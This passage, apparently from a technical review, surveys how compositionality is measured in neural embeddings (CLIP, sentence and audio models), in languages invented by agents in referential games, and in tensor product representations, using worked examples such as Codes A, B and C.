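Much of the later work keeps addition as the composition function and studies CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings (vectors that represent them). In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) call a set of embeddings decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per factor, such as one for colour and one for object. The vectors that minimise squared error can be computed directly, without a search. The vector for "green" is the average embedding of all the captions containing "green", minus the average embedding of all the captions. Trager and colleagues call such vectors "ideal words".

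Additive structure might arise from the way CLIP is trained. Training treats the inner product of a caption vector and an image vector as a log-probability, so adding vectors amounts to multiplying probabilities. If the image vectors span the whole space, caption embeddings are exactly decomposable if and only if the model treats the factors as independent given any image. Real factors are only roughly independent. For example, "green house" can also mean a building for plants. When an image generator received the ordinary embedding of this phrase, "house" affected the meaning of "green", whereas the sum of the ideal words produced houses that were green.

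On MIT-States, a collection of images labelled with pairs such as "sliced banana", replacing 28,175 caption embeddings with combinations of 360 ideal words raised accuracy from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe images, the same method lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. The additive approximation thus kept most of the information CLIP uses for this task and removed some noise. However, the ideal words were averages that included captions for every pair, so this did not test new combinations.

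Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, identify what an additive fit leaves out. For two factors with two values each, the leftover is the interaction term

(w₀₀ − w₀₁ − w₁₀ + w₁₁) / 4

where w₀₁, for example, is the embedding for the first value of one factor and the second value of the other. The fit is exact only if this term is zero. For the second digit of Code B, it is (0 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.5. The same condition underlies the well-known word analogy in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

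The most systematic survey of vision models so far is by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They measure fit with R², the share of the variation among embeddings that the sums account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared reconstruction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean embedding)

Plain R² is 1 for Code A and 0.5 for Code B. It is undefined for Code C, which has no variation to explain, so an empty representation can't get a perfect score. Uselis and colleagues first rescale the embeddings so that a few dominant directions can't inflate the result. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO model families and three image datasets with known factors, R² was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with a higher R² were also better at recognising attributes in unseen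 combinations.

Uselis and colleagues prove that additive structure is necessary for this kind of generalisation when factors have two values and linear classifiers are trained by gradient descent. The proof assumes that the classifiers get every combination right after training on any permitted subset of combinations, and that the choice of subset doesn't change the probabilities they assign. Under these assumptions, the embeddings must be sums of one vector per factor, and the directions that change different factors must be at right angles to each other. The assumption about probabilities is very strong, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. The theorem describes what perfect generalisation would need, so it doesn't rule out that a model with an R² of 0.5 could generalise fairly well.

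A newer study, *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026), raises the question of whether recognising a new combination requires adding the vectors for its parts. Vaish, Dashti and colleagues estimated vectors for attributes and objects from images of some pairs, then tested several models on images of other pairs. One method added the two vectors and compared each image with the sum. Another compared the image with each vector separately and added the two similarity scores. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of their two CLIP models on unseen pairs.

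| Dataset | Adding the vectors | Scoring them separately |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| Clothing16K | 63.8% | 95.4% |
| UT-Zappos | 29.5% | 18.0% |

Vaish and colleagues attribute the exception to the narrow range of images in UT-Zappos, where materials and types of shoe are closely linked. When they rescaled the embeddings to spread them out, a version of separate scoring performed as well as addition.

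If similarity were a plain inner product, the two methods would give identical results, because the inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products. Their results differ because they normalise the vectors in different ways. The results therefore weaken one argument for additive structure, but they aren't evidence against it. A model can recognise a new pair if the attribute and the object are each easy to read from the embedding, even if the embedding as a whole is far from the sum of two parts.

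Additive structure can also be a drawback. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) finds that CLIP and SigLIP2 embeddings of a scene are close to the sum of separate embeddings for its object and its background. The background therefore remains prominent in the scene's embedding, which may explain why these models make mistakes based on it.

### Words, sentences and sounds

A stricter test leaves out a combination, fits the part vectors on the rest, and predicts the missing embedding. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, applied this test to 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as location and film genre, and compared the results with a baseline in which the labels were shuffled. For SBERT, a model designed to produce sentence embeddings, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings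 was 0.78, against 0.49 with shuffled labels. The correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction in 59% of cases, against 4% for the baseline.

Cosine similarity can be misleading without the shuffled-label baseline. An untrained version of the language model BERT scored 0.9884, higher than any trained model in the study, but shuffled labels gave 0.9882. Its embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, much like Code C. For SBERT, Guo and colleagues report that additive structure declines at the last layer, where cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled score falls further, so the advantage over the baseline is largest at that layer, at 0.29 compared with 0.11 one layer earlier.

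Retrieval is an imperfect remedy. With the untrained BERT, the correct embedding was still among the nearest five in 44% of cases, the same share as after a million training steps. Some of the additive structure may therefore come from words the sentences share rather than from anything the network learned.

Single words gave weaker results. Guo and colleagues tried to rebuild word2vec embeddings from roots and suffixes, treating "weightily" as "weight" plus "y" plus "ly". The average cosine similarity for held-out words was only 0.44, although this was higher than with shuffled labels.

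Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, extended the test to recordings of everyday sounds. They studied CLAP, which learns from many kinds of audio paired with text, and two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Their larger dataset, FSD50K, supplied 39,680 clips with 1,289 combinations of labels, such as speech together with music. They averaged the embeddings of clips with the same labels, held out about a fifth of the combinations, and predicted the held-out averages by adding one vector per sound source. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data.

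Besides shuffling the labels, Xue and colleagues used a label-overlap baseline that doesn't compose anything. It either copies the embedding of the training combination with the most similar labels or averages the training embeddings, giving more weight to those with more labels in common. Each cell in the table shows the additive prediction, then the shuffled baseline, then the label-overlap baseline.

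| Model | Cosine similarity (higher is better) | Relative error (lower is better) | Correct embedding among nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.67 / 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 1.03 / 0.81 | 57% / 4% / 52% |
| HuBERT | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.25 | 8% / 4% / 14% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.48 / 0.50 / 0.35 | 7% / 4% / 11% |

CLAP has the lowest cosine similarity and the largest error, but it is the only one of the three models for which addition beats both baselines. For the speech models, copying from similar combinations works better than adding sources. CLAP's advantage over label overlap is small, and its remaining error is large. Results are mixed on a second dataset of household recordings, which has only 66 combinations. CLAP's training on varied sounds and text may explain its advantage, but the three models also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't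 isolate the cause.

### What addition cannot represent

A good additive fit on held-out combinations shows that each part makes roughly the same contribution wherever it appears. But addition gives the same result in any order, which is why Buridan's sums of word meanings failed. It also gives the same result under any grouping, so "big dogs and cats" gets one representation for both of its readings. Andreas's matrices A and B solve the problem of order by treating the first and second parts differently. But they wouldn't help with Code B, because the result is still a colour term plus a shape term.

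Scenes with several objects raise a related problem called binding. A red square with a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a red circle with a blue square, so the sum of the colour and shape vectors is the same for both scenes. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) rebuilds CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes from vectors for whole objects and from vectors for single attributes, with separate vectors for the first and second positions. The table shows R² for trained and untrained networks.

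| Embeddings | Rebuilt from objects | Rebuilt from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, trained | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Captions, untrained | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Images, trained | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Images, untrained | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Attributes account for most of the variation, but the remainder contained the information about which colour went with which shape. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the attribute vectors and trained simple classifiers on what was left. The classifiers identified individual attributes with only about 5% accuracy, yet they identified the objects with 99% accuracy for captions and 85% for images. Sums of attribute vectors can therefore have a high R² and still lack the information that a task needs.

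Subtracting one object's vector from a scene embedding and adding another's gave an embedding that matched the edited scene almost perfectly, so the vectors for whole objects are more than a statistical summary. But these vectors don't seem to follow a simple rule. When Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's image embeddings from lists of attributes, the predictions for scenes made of unseen objects identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. Combining object vectors across captions and images also works badly. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), averaging the caption vectors of several objects into one query cut the rate at which the right image appeared in the top ten from 0.230 to 0.094.

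Models that produce a single vector per scene can learn binding. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes, and with enough different objects in training, some of them recognised unseen objects almost perfectly. Sums of attribute vectors could not reproduce this ability, but adding a term that multiplied the vectors together could. Tensor products, which bind a filler to its role, also rely on multiplication. The formula with this multiplied term failed to recover objects from the embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2.

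## Scoring invented languages by distance and information

To compute tree reconstruction error, an evaluator has to choose a composition function. Researchers who study emergent languages (codes that artificial agents invent while learning to solve a task together) mostly use scores that don't require this choice. Some scores compare distances between meanings with distances between messages. Others measure how much a symbol reveals about an attribute such as colour. The evaluator usually still has to describe each object by its attributes, and every score depends on some assumption about what a compositional message looks like.

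### Referential games and iterated learning

Most emergent languages come from a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes a common version, the referential game. One neural network, the sender, takes an object such as a red circle as input and produces a message, usually a short sequence of symbols. Another network, the receiver, gets the message and several candidate objects and has to pick the sender's object. A correct choice earns both networks a reward, and training adjusts their weights to make rewards more frequent. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so any code the networks come to share develops through the game. In a related version, the reconstruction game, the receiver gets no candidates and has to reproduce the object from the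 message alone.

The game rewards only success, and Code B works as well as Code A for identifying the four coloured shapes. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys about ten years of these experiments and concludes that compositional languages need some extra pressure to emerge. One such pressure is a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings, which prevents the agents from giving every meaning its own symbol. Resetting the receiver from time to time also helps, perhaps because the sender then needs a language that a new receiver can learn quickly.

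In iterated learning, a tutor teaches its language to a pupil that knows nothing, and the pupil then becomes the tutor of the next pupil. Each pupil sees signals for only some of the possible meanings and has to guess the rest. A pupil can work out a regular pattern from a sample, but it can't guess an arbitrary signal it has never seen, so arbitrary signals tend to disappear.

This bottleneck alone would favour Code C as much as Code A, because a message that never changes is very easy to guess. The pupils in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) also practise recovering each meaning from their own signal for it, which discourages using one signal for everything. Meanings and signals are 16-bit strings, so there are 65,536 possible meanings, and each pupil learns from the tutor's signals for 320 of them.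 The first tutor's language is arbitrary. When all meanings were equally common, the languages became almost perfectly compositional within about 20 generations, as measured by an entropy-based score explained below.

### Topographic similarity

In a compositional language, a small change in meaning should produce a small change in the message. Topographic similarity turns this into a correlation over all pairs of objects x and y:

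topographic similarity = ρ( d(x, y), d′(m(x), m(y)) )

Here m(x) is the message for x, d is a distance between meanings, d′ is a distance between messages, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the distances rather than their sizes. A common choice for d is the number of attributes that differ. For d′, nearly everyone uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one message into the other.

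The four coloured shapes form six pairs.

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Message distance in Code A | Message distance in Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Code A scores 1 because its message distances equal the meaning distances. Code B scores −0.5 because the pairs that differ most in meaning have similar messages. Code C has no score because all its message distances are 0, and a correlation is undefined without variation. Among the 24 codes that give every object its own message, the 8 labelled "compositional" in the first section score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so the average score is 0.

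The result for Code B depends on describing the objects by colour and shape. Suppose we replace colour with a new attribute that has one value for the red circle and the blue square and another for the red square and the blue circle. The second digit of Code B gives this attribute and the first gives the shape, so Code B now scores 1 and Code A scores −0.5. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* and point out that if all combinations are equally common, the data give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

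They also trained agents with scrambled labels, so that the receiver had to report abstract attributes that mixed colour and shape. The resulting languages were compositional with respect to the scrambled attributes but not with respect to colour and shape. A low score can therefore mean that the agents' language has parts the evaluator didn't think of.

### Scores based on information and counting

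Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message is devoted to one attribute. For messages of length L,

positional disentanglement = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(mⱼ; a₁) − I(mⱼ; a₂) ] / H(mⱼ)

where mⱼ is the symbol in position j. The entropy H(mⱼ) measures how unpredictable that symbol is, in bits, and the mutual information I(mⱼ; a) is the number of bits it reveals about attribute a. For each position, a₁ is the attribute about which the symbol reveals most, and a₂ is the runner-up. The convention is to skip any position whose symbol never changes.

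In Code A, each digit reveals one bit about its own attribute and nothing about the other, so the score is 1. In Code B, the first digit gives the shape and scores 1. The second digit depends on colour and shape together but by itself reveals nothing about either, so it scores 0. The average is 0.5. Code C again has no score, because neither digit changes.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces the symbol in a position with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. Languages score higher when a symbol means the same thing wherever it appears. In Code A, the number of 1s is 0 for the red circle, 2 for the blue square and 1 for the other two objects. This count gives half a bit about colour and half a bit about shape, so Code A scores 0. In Code B, the number of 1s gives one bit about colour and half a bit about shape.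 The entropy of this count is 1.5 bits, so Code B scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.33. Oddly, Code B scores higher than Code A, because Code A uses the digit 0 for red in one position and for circle in the other.

Context independence also assumes that symbols have fixed meanings. For each concept c, such as red, let s_c be the symbol that most reliably indicates it. The score is the average over all concepts of

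p(s_c | c) × p(c | s_c)

The first factor is the probability that a message about c contains the symbol, which falls if the language has synonyms. The second is the probability that a message containing the symbol is about c, which falls if the symbol has several meanings. Code A scores 0.67, because a message containing a 0 is about something red only two times in three. Code B scores 0.54. Code C's messages convey no information, but it still scores 0.50, because every red object gets a 0 and half of the objects that get a 0 are red.

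Conflict count goes back to positions. The evaluator assigns each position to an attribute, finds the value that each symbol in that position usually goes with, and counts the exceptions. The score is the count for the assignment with the fewest exceptions:

conflict count = min over assignments of Σ (uses of a symbol in a position that break its usual meaning)

A lower score is better. Code A has no conflicts, Code B has 2, both in the second digit, and Code C has 4, the most possible for any code for these objects. The definition works only if messages have as many symbols as the objects have attributes.

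| Score | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Context independence | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Conflict count (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Concept best matching, a newer score from 2024, pairs each symbol with at most one concept and each concept with at most one symbol. A standard algorithm finds the pairing that produces the most matches between messages and phrases describing the objects. The score is the share of concepts in the phrases that the paired symbols express. It is the easiest of these scores to interpret because the evaluator can read the pairing as a dictionary. But a language with fewer symbols than concepts can't score well. Code A has two symbols for four concepts, so at least two concepts would have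 no symbol.

### Where the scores disagree

The scores often agree on simple languages. Kuciński and colleagues had agents describe two-attribute objects in two-symbol messages, sent through a channel that sometimes garbled them. Average topographic similarity was 0.79 without noise and peaked at 0.87 with moderate noise. Conflict count, context independence and positional disentanglement followed the same general pattern.

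Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) ran an early test on harder cases in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. They built nine codes for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes, so they knew what structure each code had. One was what they call "trivially compositional", meaning that the meaning of a message is the overlap of the meanings of its symbols, as "blue circle" applies to whatever is both blue and a circle. (Lookup tables are "trivial" in a different sense.) Natural languages often combine meanings in other ways. For instance, a good cook isn't just someone who is a cook and a good person. Two of the codes were random pairings with no structure, and the other six were meant to be compositional in less simple ways.

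| Code | How it works |
|---|---|
| Order-sensitive | A symbol names a colour in the first position and a shape in the second |
| Negation | There is a word for boxes, and circles are "not box" |
| Context-sensitive | The message gives the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the receiver needs |
| Entangled | Colours and shapes have numbers, and the two symbols give their difference and their sum, counting in a cycle of ten |
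| Rotated | The same, but without the cycle |
| Diagonal | One symbol gives the sum of the two numbers, and the other picks out one object among those with that sum |

By this classification, Code A is order-sensitive, while Code B is close to the entangled code because its second digit mixes colour and shape.

Tree reconstruction error was the only measure that scored all six of these codes as highly compositional. Topographic similarity, context independence, conflict count and the two disentanglement scores detected compositionality only in the simplest cases, such as negation and sensitivity to order. A receiver trained on 80% of the objects did poorly on the remaining 20% for most of the six codes, so a test on new combinations would also have failed to identify most of them as compositional. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiver may have been too weak to learn these codes.

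The success of tree reconstruction error depended on the composition function. Korbak and colleagues got good results by multiplying the colour and shape vectors by fitted matrices and adding the products. When they used a small neural network instead, even the random codes looked compositional. The matrix version could handle some mixing of colour and shape because it scores every possible symbol and picks the one with the highest score. If the colour has number p and the shape has number q, then the score 2kp + 2kq − k² for symbol k is a colour term plus a shape term, but it is highest when k = p + q. This method doesn't work for the second digit of Code B, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

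Not everyone would agree that the entangled code should score highly. It is compositional in that a rule generates every message, but none of its symbols means anything an English speaker would recognise as a part of the object. The test therefore measures agreement with one view of compositionality, though it does show that the popular scores reflect a narrower view than the homomorphism definition does.

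A more recent comparison, *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), uses languages invented by agents trained in two steps. The sender first learned words for single concepts by describing sets of objects that had only one concept in common, such as blue things of various shapes. It then combined these words to describe objects with several concepts. Carmeli and colleagues scored the languages with positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, context independence, concept best matching and adjusted mutual information, but not topographic similarity.

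Adjusted mutual information compares whole messages with whole phrases:

adjusted mutual information = [ I(M; P) − E ] / [ max(H(M), H(P)) − E ]

Here M is the message, P is the phrase that describes the object, and E is the mutual information expected by chance.

Across the experiments, context independence correlated with concept best matching at 0.89. Adjusted mutual information correlated with concept best matching at 0.76 and with context independence at 0.70. The three scores therefore probably measure much the same thing, but they can still give completely different results for a particular language. The table averages results over five runs for agents that went through both training steps.

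| Score | Lists of five attributes | Coloured shapes | Pairs of digits | QR codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Context independence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Concept best matching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

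The QR codes were meant to be a non-compositional data set. They contain the same information as the lists of attributes, but in square patterns of dots where no region corresponds to an attribute. In one example, two objects differed only in that one was ceramic and the other leather, yet the sender's five-word messages for them had no words in common. Adjusted mutual information was still close to perfect, and reached 1.00 in some runs.

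This happens because when phrases and messages match one to one, I(M; P), H(M) and H(P) are all equal, so the score is 1 regardless of the messages' internal structure. Code A and Code B therefore get the same score. In another version of the game, the QR-code languages scored only 0.19 and 0.27, although the agents were still right about 90% of the time. The scores were probably low because messages and phrases no longer matched one to one.

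Positional disentanglement has the opposite problem. For the lists of attributes, it was 0.05 for a language that had perfect results on three of the other scores. The sender in these experiments transmits an unordered collection of words, so position carries no meaning and the score is unsuitable. Some disagreements between scores therefore come from the form of the language rather than how compositional it is.

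### Synonyms, free word order and other variation

Natural languages have synonyms and words with several meanings, and many allow fairly free word order. Most of the scores penalise at least one of these features. Negation is also a problem, because adding one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Bailey and colleagues cite estimates that 9% to 32% of English sentences contain a negation.

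Suppose a language with free word order describes the coloured shapes using r for red, b for blue, c for circle and s for square. Its messages are "rc" for the red circle, "sr" for the red square, "cb" for the blue circle and "bs" for the blue square. Each symbol has a fixed meaning, and only the order of colour and shape varies. Any two messages are at Levenshtein distance 2, so topographic similarity is undefined, as it is for Code C. Positional disentanglement is 0, and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which ignores order, is 1.

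Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, argues that the usual scores measure how regular a language is, and that a language can be compositional without being very regular. Conklin and Kenny Smith trained pairs of networks on a reconstruction game with simple meanings, each made of roles such as subject and verb. Using the languages they developed, the networks conveyed roughly 97.5% of held-out meanings correctly. But average topographic similarity was only 0.14 to 0.21, depending on network size, and positional disentanglement was 0.08 to 0.24. Even an artificial language with perfectly regular structure had a topographic similarity of only 0.62. Part of the reason may be the Levenshtein distance, which can be small even when every position changes. For example, it is 2 for "abc" and "bca", since moving the "a" to the end takes one deletion and one insertion.

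Conklin's alternative is to measure variation separately. The starting point is a table of probabilities, estimated by counting:

P(symbol in position p | word meaning in role r) = count(both together) / count(word meaning in role r)

Conklin derives four measures from this table, each running from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for maximum variation. Synonymy is low when each word meaning has one symbol, and homonymy is low when each symbol has one word meaning. Entanglement reflects how much the same part of a message encodes several roles, and word-order freedom reflects how much a role's position varies. The four measures averaged 0.99 for a random language and 0.50 to 0.69 for the languages that emerged, which were therefore far from random despite their low topographic similarity. Smaller networks produced more regular languages.

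This is a good explanation of why the scores are low, but it doesn't establish that the languages are compositional. Conklin treats success on held-out meanings as the sign of compositionality, so by definition a language that generalises well is compositional with variation. Anyone who thinks that networks can generalise without compositional structure will not be persuaded. A later section takes up the separate empirical question of whether high scores go with good performance.

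De Ponte and colleagues provide some independent support for treating irregularity as normal. When they made some meanings much more common than others, the languages still became compositional overall, but the signals for the most common meanings became regular more slowly. A pupil meets these signals often enough to memorise them. In English, too, the very common verb "be" has irregular forms such as "am" and "were", while rare verbs are regular. Such exceptions would lower a score that averages over all meanings, even though they may be a by-product of the learning process that makes the rest of the language regular.

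Other scores based on entropy don't tolerate variation any better. Residual entropy, which Resnick and colleagues proposed in 2020, divides the positions of a message among the attributes and asks how uncertain each attribute remains once its positions are known. If Aᵢ is an attribute and m[pᵢ] is the part of the message assigned to it, then

residual entropy = min over divisions of the average of H(Aᵢ | m[pᵢ]) / H(Aᵢ)

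Lower scores are better. Code A scores 0, Code B scores 0.5 and Code C scores 1. This measure improves on positional disentanglement by allowing an attribute to be spread over several positions, but those positions must still be the same in every message.

De Ponte and colleagues reverse the direction. They pair each bit of the meaning with a different bit of the signal, measure how uncertain the signal bit is once the meaning bit is known, and subtract the average uncertainty from 1. Code A scores 1 and Code B scores 0.5. Code C can also score 1, because a signal that never changes is never uncertain. This doesn't mislead them because they also report expressivity, the number of distinct signals in use divided by the number available, which is only 1/4 for Code C.

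### Whether to settle on two measures

Bailey and colleagues recommend that researchers converge on topographic similarity and generalisation (accuracy on held-out objects). These are already the most popular choices, each appearing in 26 of the 35 studies they tabulate. Their main argument is that the other scores require a complete list of the concepts in each object, which is rarely available for natural images. To their knowledge, only these two have proved usable without such a list. Topographic similarity needs only a distance between meanings, which researchers can compute from the vectors that a neural network produces for the images.

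Their survey also describes tree reconstruction error and similar methods as the most direct and reliable, where researchers can use them. Their preference for topographic similarity therefore seems mostly practical. Most of this research uses small artificial worlds whose attributes are known, and there it is less clear why researchers should give up the more reliable measure.

Bailey and colleagues accept the objection about variation and propose to address it with a family of topographic similarity scores that use different distances. For languages with free word order, they suggest Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct symbols two messages share divided by the number of distinct symbols across both. The free-order code above then scores 1, but Code A scores 0 because "01" and "10" contain the same symbols and so count as identical. Code B also scores 0. Researchers therefore need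 to know whether order matters in a language before they can choose the right distance. If they try several distances and report the best result, they will also tend to overstate how compositional their languages are. Bailey and colleagues know of no systematic study of how the alternatives behave.

A family of scores would also make studies harder to compare, and ease of comparison is one of the main benefits of a standard. Boldt and Mortensen observe that topographic similarity is already more of a family than a single score. Nearly all the studies in the survey use Levenshtein distance for messages, but for meanings they use cosine, Hamming, Levenshtein or Euclidean distance.

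For natural images, researchers must also choose which network supplies the distances between meanings. Two of the surveyed studies used a separately trained vision network and found that topographic similarity was a poor guide to generalisation. Bailey and colleagues therefore favour using the agents' own representations, which makes sense if the agents categorise objects differently from the vision network. But a sender that ignored shape could then score well, since neither its representations nor its messages would vary with shape. Accuracy on held-out objects would reveal this failure if the receiver had to tell apart objects of the same colour, which is a good reason to report accuracy alongside topographic similarity.

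## Finding symbols, roles and subroutines inside a network

The scores for invented languages rely on messages having visible parts. A vector inside a network has none, so anyone looking for symbols there must first decide what would count as finding one. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher van Gelder (1989) distinguished two ways a whole can be made of parts.

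### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

In concatenative composition, the whole literally contains its parts, as the formula "P & Q" contains "P". Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. One example from van Gelder is Gödel numbering, which assigns a number to every formula of logic. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, "not P" gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but factorising the number recovers both.

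Code A is concatenative, since one digit of each message stands for the colour and the other for the shape. In Code B no digit stands for colour, but a receiver can recover the colour by comparing the digits, which match for red objects and differ for blue ones. Code B is therefore functionally compositional. Code C is neither, because its message never changes and so carries no information about the object. This definition therefore excludes Code C, which the homomorphism equation allows. With only four objects, though, a lookup table can recover the parts from any code with distinct messages, so whether the definition excludes such tables depends on how general the procedures have to be.

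Van Gelder drew the distinction in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They held that in a classical symbol system the expression for "A and B" literally contains the expression for "A", and they explained thinking by the causal effects of such parts. According to van Gelder, networks can be compositional without being classical, because "representations of structure need not be structured representations". But van Gelder also accepted that anyone who gives up literal containment needs another explanation of how the processing works, since a symbol for "A" that isn't present can't cause the next step.

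### Binding words to positions

Recovering the parts of "cats chase dogs" from a vector is hard because the vector may not encode which animal is chasing which. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (5, 3). If the network adds word vectors, these two sum to (6, 5) whichever animal does the chasing, so "dogs chase cats" gets the same representation. This is the same binding problem that arises with shapes and colours, here applied to words and their positions.

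One way to preserve word order is to add separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But this needs a new vector for every combination of word and position, and the vector for "cats as subject" gives no information about the one for "cats as object". *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) proposed computing the vector for each combination from one vector for the word, called the filler, and another for its position, called the role. Their tensor product, written f ⊗ r, is a table containing the product of each number in the filler and each number in the role. Adding these tables gives the tensor product representation (TPR) of the whole structure.

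Let the vector for the subject role be (1, 1) and for the object role (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it has the same role in both sentences.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 5, −5 | 3, −3 |
| Sum, for "cats chase dogs" | 6, −4 | 5, −1 |
| Sum, for "dogs chase cats" | 6, 4 | 5, 1 |

The two sentences now have different representations. In the first, adding the two numbers in each row and halving the result gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1 and (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for the subject, "cats". Subtracting the second number from the first and halving the result gives (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and (5 + 1)/2 = 3, which is the vector for the object, "dogs".

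This step is called unbinding. In general, it multiplies the table by a vector u whose inner product with the wanted role is 1 and with every other role is 0:

(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) u = f₁ (r₁ · u) + f₂ (r₂ · u) + …

Every term on the right vanishes except the wanted filler. In the example, u is (½, ½) for the subject and (½, −½) for the object. Suitable vectors exist for all the roles if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For exact recovery, a sentence with three roles therefore needs role vectors of at least three numbers.

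In van Gelder's terms, a TPR can be either concatenative or only functional. If the subject role were (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), the table would have "cats" in its first column and "dogs" in its second, which is concatenation. Smolensky pointed out that most earlier networks for structured data worked this way. NETtalk, for instance, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each of seven neighbouring letters. With the role vectors in our original example, every number in the table depends on both animals, so the composition is only functional.

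A TPR is still a sum, with one term for each pair of filler and role. If colour and shape are the roles, it fits Code B no better than the additive reconstructions described earlier. But unlike a sum that uses an arbitrary vector for each pair, a TPR builds the vector for a new pair from its filler and role.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky proposed TPRs as a way to design networks, and doubted that the learning methods of 1990 could produce such representations unaided. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks now arrive at them through training. Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to explain for a network with two halves, an encoder that turns the input into a vector E and a decoder that turns E into the output. The researchers choose a set of roles and then fit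 the equation

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b until the squared error is as small as possible. W and b allow for the fact that a network may stretch, rotate or shift a TPR without changing its structure. Finally, the researchers feed the equation's vectors to the original decoder in place of E. The approximation accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the decoder still produces the entire correct output.

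Like tree reconstruction error, DISCOVER requires the researcher to supply the parts. But it measures fit by what the network does with the reconstructed vector, rather than by that vector's distance from the original. An error's effect depends on how much the decoder relies on the affected component, so a small error can matter more than a large one in a component the decoder does not use.

The simplest tests used lists of one to six letters. Networks learned to copy a list, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. For each task, McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four architectures: multi-layer perceptrons, which process the whole list at once; recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time; Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models; and a "bottleneck" Transformer, which must encode the whole list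 in one vector. They tried five role schemes on every network. The table shows the role of M in the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Two-way | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

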